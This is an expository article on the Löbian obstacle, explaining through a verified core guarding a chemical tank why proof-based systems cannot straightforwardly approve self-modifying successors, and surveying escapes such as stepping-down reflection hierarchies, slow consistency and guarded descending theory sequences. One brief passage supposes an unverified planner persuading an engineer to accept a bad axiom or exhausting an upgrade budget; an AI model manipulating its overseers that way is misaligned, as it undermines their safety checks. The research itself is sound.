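# Proposed escapes from the Löbian obstacle: can a proof-based system trust its own successors?

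## Why a proof-based core cannot simply trust its replacement

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in the theory of self-modifying programs. Roughly, a program that acts only on formal proofs cannot prove that a successor reasoning by the same rules will act safely, even when the successor is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The obstacle is named after the logician Martin Löb's 1955 theorem about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs.

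A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a program can check whether a given text is a correct proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for adding and multiplying the natural numbers and for reasoning by induction. Below, T is any formal theory at least as strong as PA. T can prove facts about computer programs because numbers can encode programs, their inputs and the steps they run. Numbers can also encode proofs, so "a proof of φ in T exists" is itself a statement of arithmetic, written Prov_T(φ). T is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves about the ordinary natural numbers is true.

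Proof is an attractive way to guard a dangerous machine because it covers every case, not just the ones someone tested. It is also a natural requirement for software that rewrites itself. Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that if self-modifications had to carry proofs, one could prove properties even of systems that change while running. This approach runs into difficulty when the program being replaced is the one that checks the proofs.

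### A core guarding a tank

Take a chemical plant with a pressure tank. A planner, perhaps very capable and not verified at all, proposes commands for the valves and pumps. Between the planner and the hardware sits a small verified program, the core. It works with a mathematical model of the tank in which P(c, t) is the pressure, in whole units, t ticks of the clock after command c takes effect. A command here can be an entire control routine, so that it makes sense to ask what happens for ever after. With L as the pressure limit, define:

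Safe(c): for every t, P(c, t) ≤ L.

The core passes c only if the planner supplies a proof of Safe(c) in T. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, but checking it is mechanical, so the core can stay small. The proof is about a model of the tank, so it protects the real tank only as far as the model is accurate. All verification has this limit, which is unrelated to Löb's theorem.

Safe(c) is a Π1 statement, a claim that a mechanically checkable property holds for every number. One bad tick would refute it, and a computer could find that tick. "Every request to vent the tank is eventually answered" is a Π2 statement because it says that for every request there is some later tick at which the valve opens. No finite wait refutes it, because the valve might still open later. Further alternations of "for every" and "there is" give Π3, Π4 and so on. The classes that begin with "there is" are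 called Σ1, Σ2 and so on.

Suppose the core can also install a replacement for itself, and an engineer has rewritten the proof checker to run faster. For the old core to approve the new code, T has to prove that the two checkers give the same answer on every pair of a proof and a command. This is ordinary program verification. The claim is only about the outputs of two programs, so proving it doesn't require assuming that the theorems of T are true. The new core passes exactly the same commands as the old one, so whatever reason the plant's owners had for relying on the old core also applies to the new one.

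A more ambitious planner proposes a successor that will search for its own proofs in T and act on what it finds, without submitting anything to the old core, which by then is gone. Suppose also that installing a successor has to meet the same standard as opening a valve: T must prove that the pressure will never exceed L. The core now needs a conclusion about the tank, where the faster checker required only a conclusion about code. This is where the obstacle enters. What makes the difference is the conclusion that T has to reach. Even an exact copy of the core raises the problem once T must prove that the tank stays safe under the copy's control. (One proposed way out changes the standard, so that it asks only for a proof that safety proofs will exist, as in Payor (2025), *Working through a small tiling result*.)

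Finally, the successor might reason in a stronger theory T′, with axioms that T lacks. It could then approve useful commands whose safety T cannot prove. But every proof in T is also a proof in T′, and T can prove this. If T could prove that proofs in T′ are reliable, it could also prove that its own are. A successor that uses a stronger theory is therefore at least as hard to approve as one that uses T.

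### From "proved safe" to "safe"

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff state the standard as a criterion of action. An agent has a goal G, and it performs an action b only if

T ⊢ Do(b) → (G or Null),

where ⊢ means "proves", Do(b) is the statement that the agent performs b, and Null means that nothing of consequence happens. For a valve command on the tank this comes down to T ⊢ Safe(b).

Let the action be the installation of a successor S. By examining the source code of S, the core can obtain a proof in T of the following:

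(1) For every command c, if S issues c, then Prov_T(Safe(c)).

The criterion of action demands something else:

(2) For every command c, if S issues c, then Safe(c).

What would carry the core from (1) to (2) is

(3) For every command c, if Prov_T(Safe(c)), then Safe(c).

If T is consistent, it does not prove (3), even though anyone who thinks T is sound will accept (3). By Löb's theorem, T proves Prov_T(φ) → φ only if it proves φ. Suppose the command d opens the inlet fully and shuts the relief valve, and the pressure in the model passes L at tick 40. Calculating the first forty ticks is enough to prove in T that d is unsafe. If T also proved (3), it would prove the case of (3) for d, and therefore, by Löb's theorem, Safe(d). T would then be inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a core relying on T would pass every command.

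The core can sometimes get by with (2), which is weaker than (3), by working out which commands S will issue and checking them one at a time. But then the successor contributes nothing that the core could not have done alone. *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report*, argues that an agent able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Fallenstein and Soares call the resulting requirement the Vingean principle. A parent must reason about its successor's actions only in general terms. In the formal set-up, the actions must therefore appear under a quantifier ("for every command that S issues"), never as a list that the parent has computed beforehand. A core that follows this rule cannot check the commands individually, and (3) is the obvious alternative.

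The obstacle does not arise for a specific proof that the core can check. For any specific number p, T proves "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ", a fact that Kolmakov (2019) cites as small reflection in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*. If p codes a proof of φ, then T proves φ; if it does not, T can verify that by inspecting p. A core that stays in place and checks each proof as it arrives therefore never runs into Löb's theorem. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the core has to endorse proofs that nobody has found yet, knowing only that they will exist.

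The same gap appears between two machines when neither is the other's successor. In an example from *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, an essay written during a MIRI workshop, an AI that reasons in PA comes across an automated theorem prover that also works in PA, and verifies that it functions correctly. The prover then displays a lemma the AI could use. The AI can derive only that a proof of the lemma exists, and it cannot derive the lemma from that. The post *a simple model of the loebstacle* describes a simpler case, a sequence of agents that all use PA and choose between continuing, quitting and exploding. Each agent goes through pairs of an action and a utility, from the highest utility down, and takes the first action that PA proves to be worth at least the paired utility. The post's first result is that self-trust fails even in this model.

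### Löb's theorem

The theorem began as an answer to a puzzle. Gödel had shown in 1931 that a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is unprovable, if the theory is consistent. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, a sentence equivalent to its own provability. Is it provable, or does the theory leave it open? Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that it is provable, and a referee suggested the more general statement that now carries his name:

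If T ⊢ Prov_T(A) → A, then T ⊢ A.

The proof uses three facts about provability, stated here as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives them for PA. They also hold for the other theories considered here.

- D1. If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ Prov_T(A).
- D2. T ⊢ Prov_T(A → B) → (Prov_T(A) → Prov_T(B)).
- D3. T ⊢ Prov_T(A) → Prov_T(Prov_T(A)).

D1 holds because T can check any actual proof, and D2 holds because a single inference step can join two proofs. D3 holds because the reasoning behind D1 can be carried out inside T. The argument also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property expressible in arithmetic, the lemma gives a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Assume that T ⊢ Prov_T(A) → A. T then proves each of the following lines.

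1. B ↔ (Prov_T(B) → A). The diagonal lemma supplies such a B.
2. Prov_T(B → (Prov_T(B) → A)). Apply D1 to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. Prov_T(B) → Prov_T(Prov_T(B) → A). Apply D2 to line 2.
4. Prov_T(B) → (Prov_T(Prov_T(B)) → Prov_T(A)). Apply D2 again, inside line 3.
5. Prov_T(B) → Prov_T(Prov_T(B)). This is D3.
6. Prov_T(B) → Prov_T(A). Combine lines 4 and 5.
7. Prov_T(B) → A. Combine line 6 with the assumption.
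8. B. Line 7 is the right-hand side of line 1.
9. Prov_T(B). Apply D1 to line 8.
10. A. Combine lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only once, at line 7. In the tank example, A could be Safe(d), and B would be equivalent to "if T proves this sentence, then command d is safe". Löb pointed out that the argument resembles a paradox in ordinary language, which uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A." If that sentence is true, then A is true. This is what the sentence claims, so the sentence is true, and A follows, for any A. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because Prov_T is not truth, but only if T does not prove that whatever it proves is true.

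Adding axioms to T does not help, because the ten-line proof of Löb's theorem uses only the diagonal lemma, the three derivability conditions and elementary logic, all of which still hold in the stronger theory. T can also carry out this proof internally, which gives the formalized version of the theorem, T ⊢ Prov_T(Prov_T(A) → A) → Prov_T(A).

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let Con(T) be the statement that T is consistent, ¬Prov_T(0 = 1), and suppose that T ⊢ Con(T). A false premise implies anything, so T ⊢ Prov_T(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent. Hence a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

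*Naturalistic trust among AIs* has a parable suggesting that this problem is more than a technical nuisance that a better formalism would remove. A mathematician accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor accepts it, and she has carefully checked that her advisor reasons exactly as she does. The advisor accepted it from her own advisor on the same grounds, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has been careful, yet nobody has ever proved the theorem. A theory with the axiom "whatever this theory proves is true" would allow exactly this kind of chain, and would be inconsistent. The essay concludes that something must decrease from link to link, so that after finitely many links the chain reaches someone who proved the theorem. In the standard approach, the strength of the theory decreases, which is an undesirable loss.

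Another limit on self-improvement is easy to confuse with the Löbian obstacle because its proof looks much the same. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider a gate that must always halt with a yes or a no when shown a proposed update. They prove that no such gate accepts all the genuine improvements and nothing else. Given any gate, one can write a candidate program that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. As they acknowledge, for a gate that judges single updates this is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, by which no program decides any nontrivial property of what other programs compute. This result does not undermine a proof-based core, which accepts only updates that come with a proof and so never aims to accept every good one. Löb's theorem is a problem for such a core because the updates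 without a proof include even a plain successor that reasons as the core does and involves no trickery.

### How much trust the core is missing

Statement (3) is one of the reflection principles, each of which asserts that every statement T proves within some class is true. The formulas for the last three rows follow Kolmakov. When φ(x) appears inside Prov_T, x stands for the numeral of the number x.

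| Principle | Formula | What it gives for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, Con(T) | ¬Prov_T(0 = 1) | No proof in T ends in a contradiction. As it turns out, this already means that every command with a safety proof in T is safe. |
| Local reflection, one sentence at a time | Prov_T(φ) → φ, a separate axiom for each sentence φ | For one named command c: if T proves Safe(c), the pressure stays within L. The claim about all commands at once follows too, by way of Con(T). |
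| Uniform reflection for Π_n | ∀x (Prov_T(φ(x)) → φ(x)), for φ in Π_n | With n = 1, the claim about safety for all commands at once, which is (3). With n = 2, also: if T proves that a controller answers every vent request, it does. |
| Full uniform reflection | ∀x (Prov_T(φ(x)) → φ(x)), for every φ | Whatever T proves about the tank in the language of arithmetic is true, however many quantifiers alternate. |

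Separate axioms for single sentences are enough for safety, even though S may issue any of infinitely many commands and (2) is a single statement about them all. This is because the local axiom for the sentence 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T).

The consistency of T is enough to give (3). Suppose T proves Safe(c) but the pressure passes L at some tick k. Then T also proves that it does, by calculating P(c, k). So T proves both Safe(c) and its negation, and is inconsistent. The same argument works for every Π1 statement, and T can carry it out. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) records essentially the same equivalence, between consistency and reflection for purely universal statements, over an arithmetic much weaker than PA. For the tank, then, the only sentence the core lacks is Con(T), which, by Gödel's theorem, T does not prove. A core that reasoned in T plus Con(T) could approve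 a successor that reasons in T, but that successor would be weaker than its parent.

Consistency is no longer enough for Π2 statements. Let U be PA together with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. U is consistent, since a contradiction in it would give a proof in PA of PA's consistency. Suppose a vent controller answers each request by searching for a contradiction in PA and opening the valve when it finds one. U proves that the controller answers every request, but the valve never opens. Ruling out such false theorems requires uniform reflection for Π2, which is equivalent to 1-consistency, meaning that T stays consistent when one adds every true Π1 statement. In general, reflection for Π_(n+1) is equivalent to n-consistency.

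The table's order from weakest to strongest is only approximate. Consistency is the weakest principle and full uniform reflection the strongest, but local reflection and the restricted uniform principles cannot all be ranked between them. Uniform reflection for Π1 is no stronger than consistency, so it is weaker than local reflection for all sentences. From Π2 up, neither restricted uniform reflection nor local reflection for all sentences implies the other. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) proves, for theories that also describe sets of numbers, that uniform reflection for one class does not imply even local reflection for the opposite class, and the argument also works for PA. Over T, uniform reflection for Π_n is equivalent to a single Π_n sentence, ψ. If T plus ψ proved local reflection for the Σ_n sentence ¬ψ, it would prove that T does not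 refute ψ. It would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. In the other direction, local reflection does not imply uniform reflection for Π2. When someone claims that one theory "trusts" another, it helps to ask which statements the trust covers, and whether it covers them one at a time or all together.

### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted more than a single approved handover. Their paper contains four demands, which later proposals meet to very different degrees.

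- Tiling. An agent should be able to approve a successor of the same design, which approves another, and so on without end, as identical tiles cover a floor. A later formulation, in the project description *seeking collaborators*, is that a set of properties tiles if, when predecessor and successor both have them, no self-modification will change them.
- No steady loss of strength. The chain should not reach its length by having each generation prove less than the one before.
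- The Vingean principle, that a parent reasons about its successor's actions only in general terms.
- Naturalistic trust. An agent is part of the world it reasons about, so a sound proof found by a machine across the room should count for as much as one found inside its own memory.

They were concerned that the most straightforward formal model of a careful self-modifying agent cannot do something a sensible agent plainly should be able to do, which suggests that the model is missing something. They did not claim that the difficulty would stop anyone from building AI, including AI that modifies itself, since an engineer can always install a successor without a proof. Fallenstein and Soares are similarly reserved. They doubt that real agents will base their behavior entirely on formal proofs, and study such agents because proof seemed to them the best formal model then available of abstract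 reasoning about a successor.

Researchers still treat the obstacle as a constraint on exact certification. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the formal barriers to recursive self-improvement. Its proposed construction replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust in the successor over a bounded horizon, which is not enough for a tank that must never exceed its limit.

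## Starting from a stronger theory and stepping down

The simplest way around the Löbian obstacle is to give the first system a stronger theory than its task requires, then give each successor a weaker theory than the one before.

Let T+1 be T together with full uniform reflection for T, the schema by which whatever T proves in the language of arithmetic is true. T+2 adds the same schema for T+1, and so on. T+ω, where ω is the first infinite ordinal, is the union of the theories T+n for all natural numbers n. The ordinals continue past ω with ω+1, ω+2, and later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω, and the hierarchy continues with them. T+(α+1) adds uniform reflection for T+α, and the theory at an infinite ordinal with no immediate predecessor, such as ω·2, is the union of all the theories below it.

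Alan Turing devised such progressions in 1939 for a different purpose. Gödel had shown that every consistent theory of this kind leaves some statements undecided, and Turing wanted to know how many of these he could settle by repeatedly adding the claim that the theory so far is reliable. Turing iterated local reflection, but Solomon Feferman switched to uniform reflection and proved in 1962 that every true statement of arithmetic follows at some level (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024, *Feferman's completeness theorem*). This seems to mean that a core high enough in the hierarchy could approve anything that is in fact safe.

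The difficulty is how to write a level down. To assert that T+ω is reliable, one needs a program that lists its axioms, and many different programs produce the same list. Suppose the planner cannot prove Safe(d), so it describes a theory as "the axioms of PA, and also 0 = 1 if the pressure under d ever passes L". If d is safe, this theory is exactly PA. But the consistency of the theory so described implies Safe(d) in one line, so anyone who accepts it as "the consistency of PA" has assumed what the planner had to prove. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh 2021) explains that Turing's completeness theorem for Π1 statements relies on a disguised description of this sort. Turing called the theorem "of no value". The height of a level means little if the planner can choose any notation, since a paper by Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger shows that a suitable presentation of ω+1 is enough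 for any true Π3 statement. The engineers therefore have to fix one standard notation for ordinals in advance, and the core has to reject all others.

### Why every chain ends

Suppose a core reasons in T+α and its successor acts only on proofs in T+β, where β is smaller than α. T+α contains uniform reflection for T+β, so the core can pass from "T+β proves that c is safe" to "c is safe", a step it could not take for its own theory. The same step covers the successor's own successors, because the successor may install one only after proving in T+β that the tank will stay safe. The level has to fall at every upgrade, because Löb's theorem rules out β = α, and with it any higher β, since T+β would then include T+α.

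The ordinals are well-ordered, which means that every non-empty collection of them has a least member. An endless chain of upgrades would produce a collection of levels with no least member. Every chain is therefore finite, however large the infinite ordinal it starts from. (Outside such a hierarchy, endless descending sequences of theories do exist.)

A core that uses T+1000 can approve a successor that uses T+999, and after a thousand such upgrades the plant runs on a core that uses T. That last core can still use all of T to check valve commands, but it cannot approve another successor that searches for its own proofs in T.

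A core at T+ω has no fixed limit on its number of upgrades. It has reflection for every T+n, so at its first upgrade it can choose n = 1,000 or n = 10^18. At one upgrade a second, 10^18 upgrades would take about 32 billion years. But the core has to choose n when it approves that first upgrade. It cannot approve a successor that will choose n later, because that would require reflection for all the T+n at once. Any proof in T+ω uses finitely many axioms and so belongs to some T+n, so this would amount to reflection for T+ω itself. A core at T+(ω+1) can delay the choice by one upgrade. A core at T+(ω·2) can choose twice, first when it steps down to T+(ω+n) and again when the chain reaches T+ω.

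### What a level is worth

Goodstein sequences give a concrete example of the loss for T = PA. To form one, we write a number in base 2, along with its exponents, the exponents of those exponents, and so on. We then replace every 2 by 3 and subtract 1. Next we write the result in base 3 in the same way, replace every 3 by 4, subtract 1, and continue with the next base. Starting from 4, which is 2^2, the sequence goes to 3^3 − 1 = 26, then to 41, 60 and 83. It reaches 0 after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0.

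The proof replaces the base with ω, so 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it. The sequence stops for the same reason that a chain of upgrades does, which is that ordinals cannot decrease forever.

All the ordinals in this argument lie below ε0, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. PA can justify induction along each ordinal below ε0, in the standard notation, but not along ε0 itself, so logicians call ε0 the proof-theoretic ordinal of PA. Walsh notes that logicians define this term in several conflicting ways, which often agree in the important cases. PA therefore proves, for each particular starting number, that the sequence ends, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove the general statement that it ends for every starting number.

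PA+1 does prove it. PA can verify that the recipe for the individual proofs works for every m, so it proves "for every m, PA proves that the sequence from m ends". Uniform reflection then gives "for every m, the sequence from m ends". Over PA, uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to induction along ε0, and the proof-theoretic ordinal of PA+1 is ε1, the next epsilon number.

A vent controller could, on request number m, run the Goodstein sequence from m to its end and then open the valve. It would answer every request, though the fourth would take longer than a human lifetime. A core at PA+1 can prove that every request gets answered, but a core at PA cannot. Stepping down also makes some pure safety statements unprovable. For example, a routine that opens the inlet fully only if it finds a contradiction in PA+n will never do so. A core one level higher can prove this, but by Gödel's theorem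 a core at PA+n cannot. Both routines are contrived, and it is hard to think of an ordinary control program whose verification would need PA+1, so the loss, though certain in principle, may be slight in practice.

### Taking smaller steps

If the only requirement is that the pressure never exceeds L, the chain doesn't need full reflection. Adding Con(T) at each level is enough, because consistency already gives reflection for Π1 statements. But the core can then no longer rely on a successor's proofs that requests get answered. PA + Con(PA) still does not prove that all Goodstein sequences end, because adding a true Π1 axiom to PA is never enough to prove that. By the usual measure, its proof-theoretic ordinal is still ε0. Walsh describes a finer measure, due to Lev Beklemishev, which counts how many times one must add consistency statements to a weak base theory to recover a theory's Π1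 theorems. On that measure, PA has ordinal ε0 and PA + Con(PA) has ε0·2.

The step can be smaller still. Friedman, Rathjen and Weiermann, in *Slow Consistency*, looked for a natural theory between PA and PA + Con(PA). They divide PA into fragments IΣ_x, where x limits the complexity of the statements to which induction applies. PA is consistent exactly when every fragment is. They also take a function F that grows so fast that PA cannot prove that F(x) has a value for every x. Slow consistency is the statement

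for every x, if F(x) has a value, then IΣ_x is consistent.

F(x) always has a value, so slow consistency and Con(PA) are both true, but they differ in what PA can prove from them. PA does not prove slow consistency itself. Such a proof would use only finitely many axioms, so it could be carried out in IΣ_k for some large k. IΣ_k can also calculate F(k), because it can carry out any finite calculation, so it would prove its own consistency.

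Slow consistency does not imply Con(PA) either. Friedman and colleagues construct a nonstandard structure containing an infinitely large number a, in which fragment a is consistent and fragment a+1 is not. The structure ends before F(a+1), so F(a+1) has no value in it, and slow consistency holds there even though PA counts as inconsistent. The structure can satisfy as much induction as any given proof could use. Friedman and colleagues also tried limiting the length of proofs instead of the fragment, but PA already proves the resulting statement, so it adds nothing.

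These steps can be very small. According to *Slow Reflection* (2016), iterating slow consistency produces exactly ε0 stages between PA and PA + Con(PA), and *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) derives that Con(PA) is equivalent to ε0 iterations of slow consistency. The number of iterations depends on how slow consistency is defined. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) gives a variant that reaches Con(PA) in two iterations.

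A smaller step also gives a core less trust in its successors. With slow consistency as its extra axiom, a core in PA can approve a successor that acts on a safety proof in IΣ_x only after it has finished calculating F(x). F(1) is 3, but F(2) is far too large for any computer to calculate. PA proves the consistency of each individual fragment without an extra axiom, so a core in plain PA can approve a successor in IΣ_1000, which can approve one in IΣ_999, and so on down to IΣ_1, for a thousand upgrades in total. In this respect PA behaves like a theory at level ω. Such a chain loses induction on statements with hundreds of alternating quantifiers, which a proof about valves is unlikely to use.

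### How serious the loss is

Stepping down plainly fails Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's demand for a chain that doesn't steadily lose strength, but it is less clear whether that matters for running a plant. Every level contains T, so a chain that starts at T+1000 never falls below T, and an engineer who would have been content with T still has everything needed to run the tank. The extra assumptions are also mild. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that PA is sound, hence that PA+1 is sound, and so on for every PA+n. Anyone who accepts ordinary mathematics has therefore already accepted PA+n, even for n as large as 10^18.

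The budget counts every upgrade equally, however minor. An unverified planner could use up the budget on a thousand trivial successors, leaving the plant unable to approve an essential repair. A very large budget, or a limit on how often the planner may submit successors, deals with this.

Starting from a higher level does not let a core prove that its own level is sound. A core at T+500 can prove that T+499 is sound but not that T+500 is, even though the engineers who wrote the axioms of T+1000 accepted both. Two cores at the same level in neighboring plants also cannot rely on each other's unseen proofs, so they lack the naturalistic trust that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked for. Stepping down can therefore keep a plant with a finite working life supplied with upgrades, but it does not explain how a reasoner could trust another of equal strength.

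### Adding strength from outside

When few steps down remain, people can add more. An engineer might replace a core at T+3 with one at T+1003. The old core cannot approve the replacement because the new one uses a stronger theory, so the engineer has to bypass the proof check. Safety then depends on the engineer being right that T+1002 is sound. This also gives the plant a way to accept changes without proof, which a planner could exploit if it could persuade the engineer to accept a bad axiom.

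An engineer who accepts ZFC and uses PA as T can prove in ZFC that the new axioms are true. The case is harder when T is the strongest theory that anyone involved accepts. Many logicians would still add the reflection principle, because they think it makes no sense to accept a theory and doubt what it proves. The philosopher Walter Dean named this view the implicit commitment thesis. Under this thesis, anyone who accepts the axioms of T is thereby committed to further statements that T does not prove, such as T's consistency.

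Dean rejects the implicit commitment thesis. His main argument, as Brauer (2022) describes it in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*, is that some respectable views of mathematics justify one theory and nothing stronger. Dean calls such positions epistemically stable. Two examples are William Tait's finitism and Daniel Isaacson's thesis that PA has a privileged place among theories of arithmetic. If someone can rationally stop at PA, accepting PA cannot commit them to PA+1. Dean also points out that reflection is generally equivalent to a strong form of transfinite induction, and it seems odd that accepting ordinary induction should commit someone to induction along ε0.

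Brauer defends a narrower thesis. If you can grasp a description of T's axioms and have no mathematical grounds for doubting them, then you have none for doubting local reflection. A ground for doubt would be a plausible scenario in which T proves φ and φ fails. Since φ follows from the axioms, some axiom would also have to fail in that scenario, and you have no grounds for thinking that any does. Brauer argues that the thesis doesn't apply to the finitist, who lacks a description of the whole theory that a finitist can recognize and accept. He concedes that Isaacson's view defeats the thesis in full generality, though not a slightly weaker version. This defense would be enough for the tank, since local reflection includes consistency. Brauer takes no position on uniform reflection, which the vent controller requires.

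*A theory of implicit commitment* (2022), by Mateusz Łełyk and Carlo Nicolai, derives uniform reflection from two assumptions that look modest. The first is that two axiomatizations have the same commitments if a simple procedure turns proofs in either into proofs in the other. The second is that if one can verify that every numerical instance of a statement is an axiom, one is committed to the general statement. T proves every instance of small reflection, "if p codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". By the first assumption, adding all these instances to T as axioms leaves its commitments unchanged. By the second, those commitments include the claim for all p and n together, which is uniform reflection. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* repeats the argument through all levels below ω² and conjectures that it goes at least to ω^ω. For a core at PA+3, that would justify a refill to any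 finite level and well beyond.

Someone who doubts the conclusion can doubt the second assumption, since T cannot always move from every instance to the generalization. Cezary Cieśliński's approach takes a similar step. He adds a predicate for what is believable, under which, roughly, all theorems of T are believable, and a generalization is believable if all its instances are. It follows that reflection is believable, but not that anyone has a duty to believe it. *Reflecting on believability* separates the strong reading of commitment found in Dean from a weaker one, on which accepting T merely entitles a person to accept reflection, and an engineer who wants to refill a core needs only that entitlement.

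*The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core* takes a middle position, holding that accepting T brings a fixed core of commitments, while any commitment to reflection depends on why one accepted T. On this view, Dean's finitist and a believer in reflection could both be reasonable. Engineers may not believe T at all and may use it just because it works. *Implicit commitments of instrumental acceptance* examines that attitude, which philosophers have studied much less.

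The sharpest dissent comes from Halbach (2026), who suspects in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* that "implicit commitment is a delusion". He argues that people who accept a theory quickly assume a structure in which it is true, or a theory of truth for it, use that to prove informally that the theory is sound, and then forget the extra resources they used. He supports this with theories that look reasonable but go wrong under reflection. One is PA with a truth predicate that respects negation, conjunction and quantification even for sentences about truth. It proves only true arithmetic, and still does after any finite number of rounds of reflection and even at level ω, but it becomes inconsistent at level ω+1. A core refilled this way could work perfectly up to and including level ω, then approve every command at level ω+1.

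This example depends on the truth predicate, and Halbach accepts that one can iterate from plain PA through at least all the levels below ε0. Engineers who start from PA and stay at finite levels can therefore justify the refill whichever side is right about implicit commitment, provided they are willing to use some mathematics beyond PA. The core cannot check that justification, because if it could, it would already be reasoning in the stronger theory and would not need the refill.

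## Endless descending sequences of theories

Chains that step down through Turing's hierarchy end because ordinals cannot decrease forever, but upgrades do not have to follow the ordinals. A chain of cores needs only a list of theories T_0, T_1, T_2 and so on, each proving that the next is reliable. If the list has no end, a core using T_0 can approve a successor using T_1, which can approve one using T_2, and nobody has to decide in advance how many upgrades the plant will get. Gödel's second theorem allows a list that never repeats, but it rules out one that returns to its starting point, because T_0 could then link the consistency proofs together and prove its own consistency.

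### Each theory trusts the next

The obvious definition is, for every n,

T_n = PA + the axioms "if T_(n+1) proves φ, then φ", for every sentence φ.

This is circular, because T_0 refers to T_1, T_1 refers to T_2, and so on, without ever reaching a theory defined independently of the others. The diagonal lemma still makes the definition legitimate by supplying a single formula that defines all the theories together. Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein proved at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 that a definition of this kind has only one solution, in the sense that if two sequences both satisfy it, PA proves that they have the same theorems at every level. Stiennon wrote up the result in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

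The proof uses Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that the sequences U and V agree at every level. Each U_n contains PA, so it proves that "U_(n+1) proves φ" and "V_(n+1) proves φ" are equivalent. U_n can therefore derive the axioms of V_n, and V_n can derive those of U_n, so the sequences agree. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves "if PA proves that U and V agree, then they agree". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they agree.

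If we delete T_0 from the naive sequence and renumber the rest, so that T_1 becomes the new T_0, the new sequence still satisfies the definition, because the definition treats every n alike. PA therefore proves that T_n and T_(n+1) have the same theorems, and in particular that if T_(n+1) is consistent, so is T_n. But T_n proves that T_(n+1) is consistent, by its axiom for the sentence 0 = 1. So T_n proves its own consistency, which means it is inconsistent.

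Stiennon gives an even shorter argument. Let every U_n be a theory whose only axiom is a contradiction. U_(n+1) proves everything, so a theory that trusts it proves everything too, and the sequence satisfies the definition. By uniqueness, the naive sequence is equivalent to this one.

### Guarding the axioms

Herreshoff's repair, in the 2013 paper with Yudkowsky, puts a condition in front of each axiom:

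Let T_n be the theory that adds to PA, for every formula φ, the axiom "if n does not encode a contradiction in ZF, then for every x, if T_(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x)".

A number encodes a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) if it is the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF. For any particular n, PA can prove or refute the condition, because this only requires checking n. If ZF is consistent, the condition always holds, so T_n proves full uniform reflection for T_(n+1). Renumbering no longer works, because the condition mentions n. If T_0 is deleted and the other theories are renumbered, the new T_0 has a condition about 1, but the definition requires one about 0. PA cannot remove this difference by proving the condition for every n, since that would amount to proving ZF consistent.

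Jacob Hilton's proof that the guarded sequence is consistent starts inside ZF by assuming that ZF is inconsistent. There is then a smallest number n that encodes a contradiction. The condition fails at n, so the extra axioms of T_n have no effect and T_n is just PA. T_(n−1) is then PA+1, T_(n−2) is PA+2, and so on back to T_0, which is PA+n. ZF proves that all of these are sound, so it proves that if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent. Equivalently, ZF proves that if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent.

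The next step takes place outside ZF. If T_0 were inconsistent, ZF could prove that it is, and from this would prove that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T_0 is too, and so are the later theories, because T_0 contains them all.

The argument treats the endless sequence as a finite chain like those in the previous section, with a length equal to the code of the first contradiction in ZF. If ZF has no contradiction, the chain never ends.

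The drawback is that if ZF is consistent, every theory in the sequence is unsound, because each one proves that ZF is inconsistent. To see this, let χ be the statement "for every n, T_n proves that ZF is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves χ. Each T_n contains PA, so T_n proves that T_(n+1) proves ZF inconsistent. The rest of the proof in T_n is by cases. If n does not encode a contradiction in ZF, the guarded axiom applies, and what T_(n+1) proves is true, so ZF is inconsistent. If n does encode a contradiction in ZF, then ZF is inconsistent. Either way T_n proves ZF inconsistent, so χ holds. PA can therefore prove that if PA proves χ, then χ holds, and by Löb's theorem PA proves χ. Since PA proves only truths about the natural numbers, χ is true.

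Despite this, a proof in T_0 that the tank's pressure never exceeds L is reliable, because the theories are consistent and every Π1 theorem of a consistent theory is true. Proofs about venting are not reliable. For example, if the vent controller from the first section were changed to search for a contradiction in ZF, it would pass inspection by any core in the sequence but would never open the valve.

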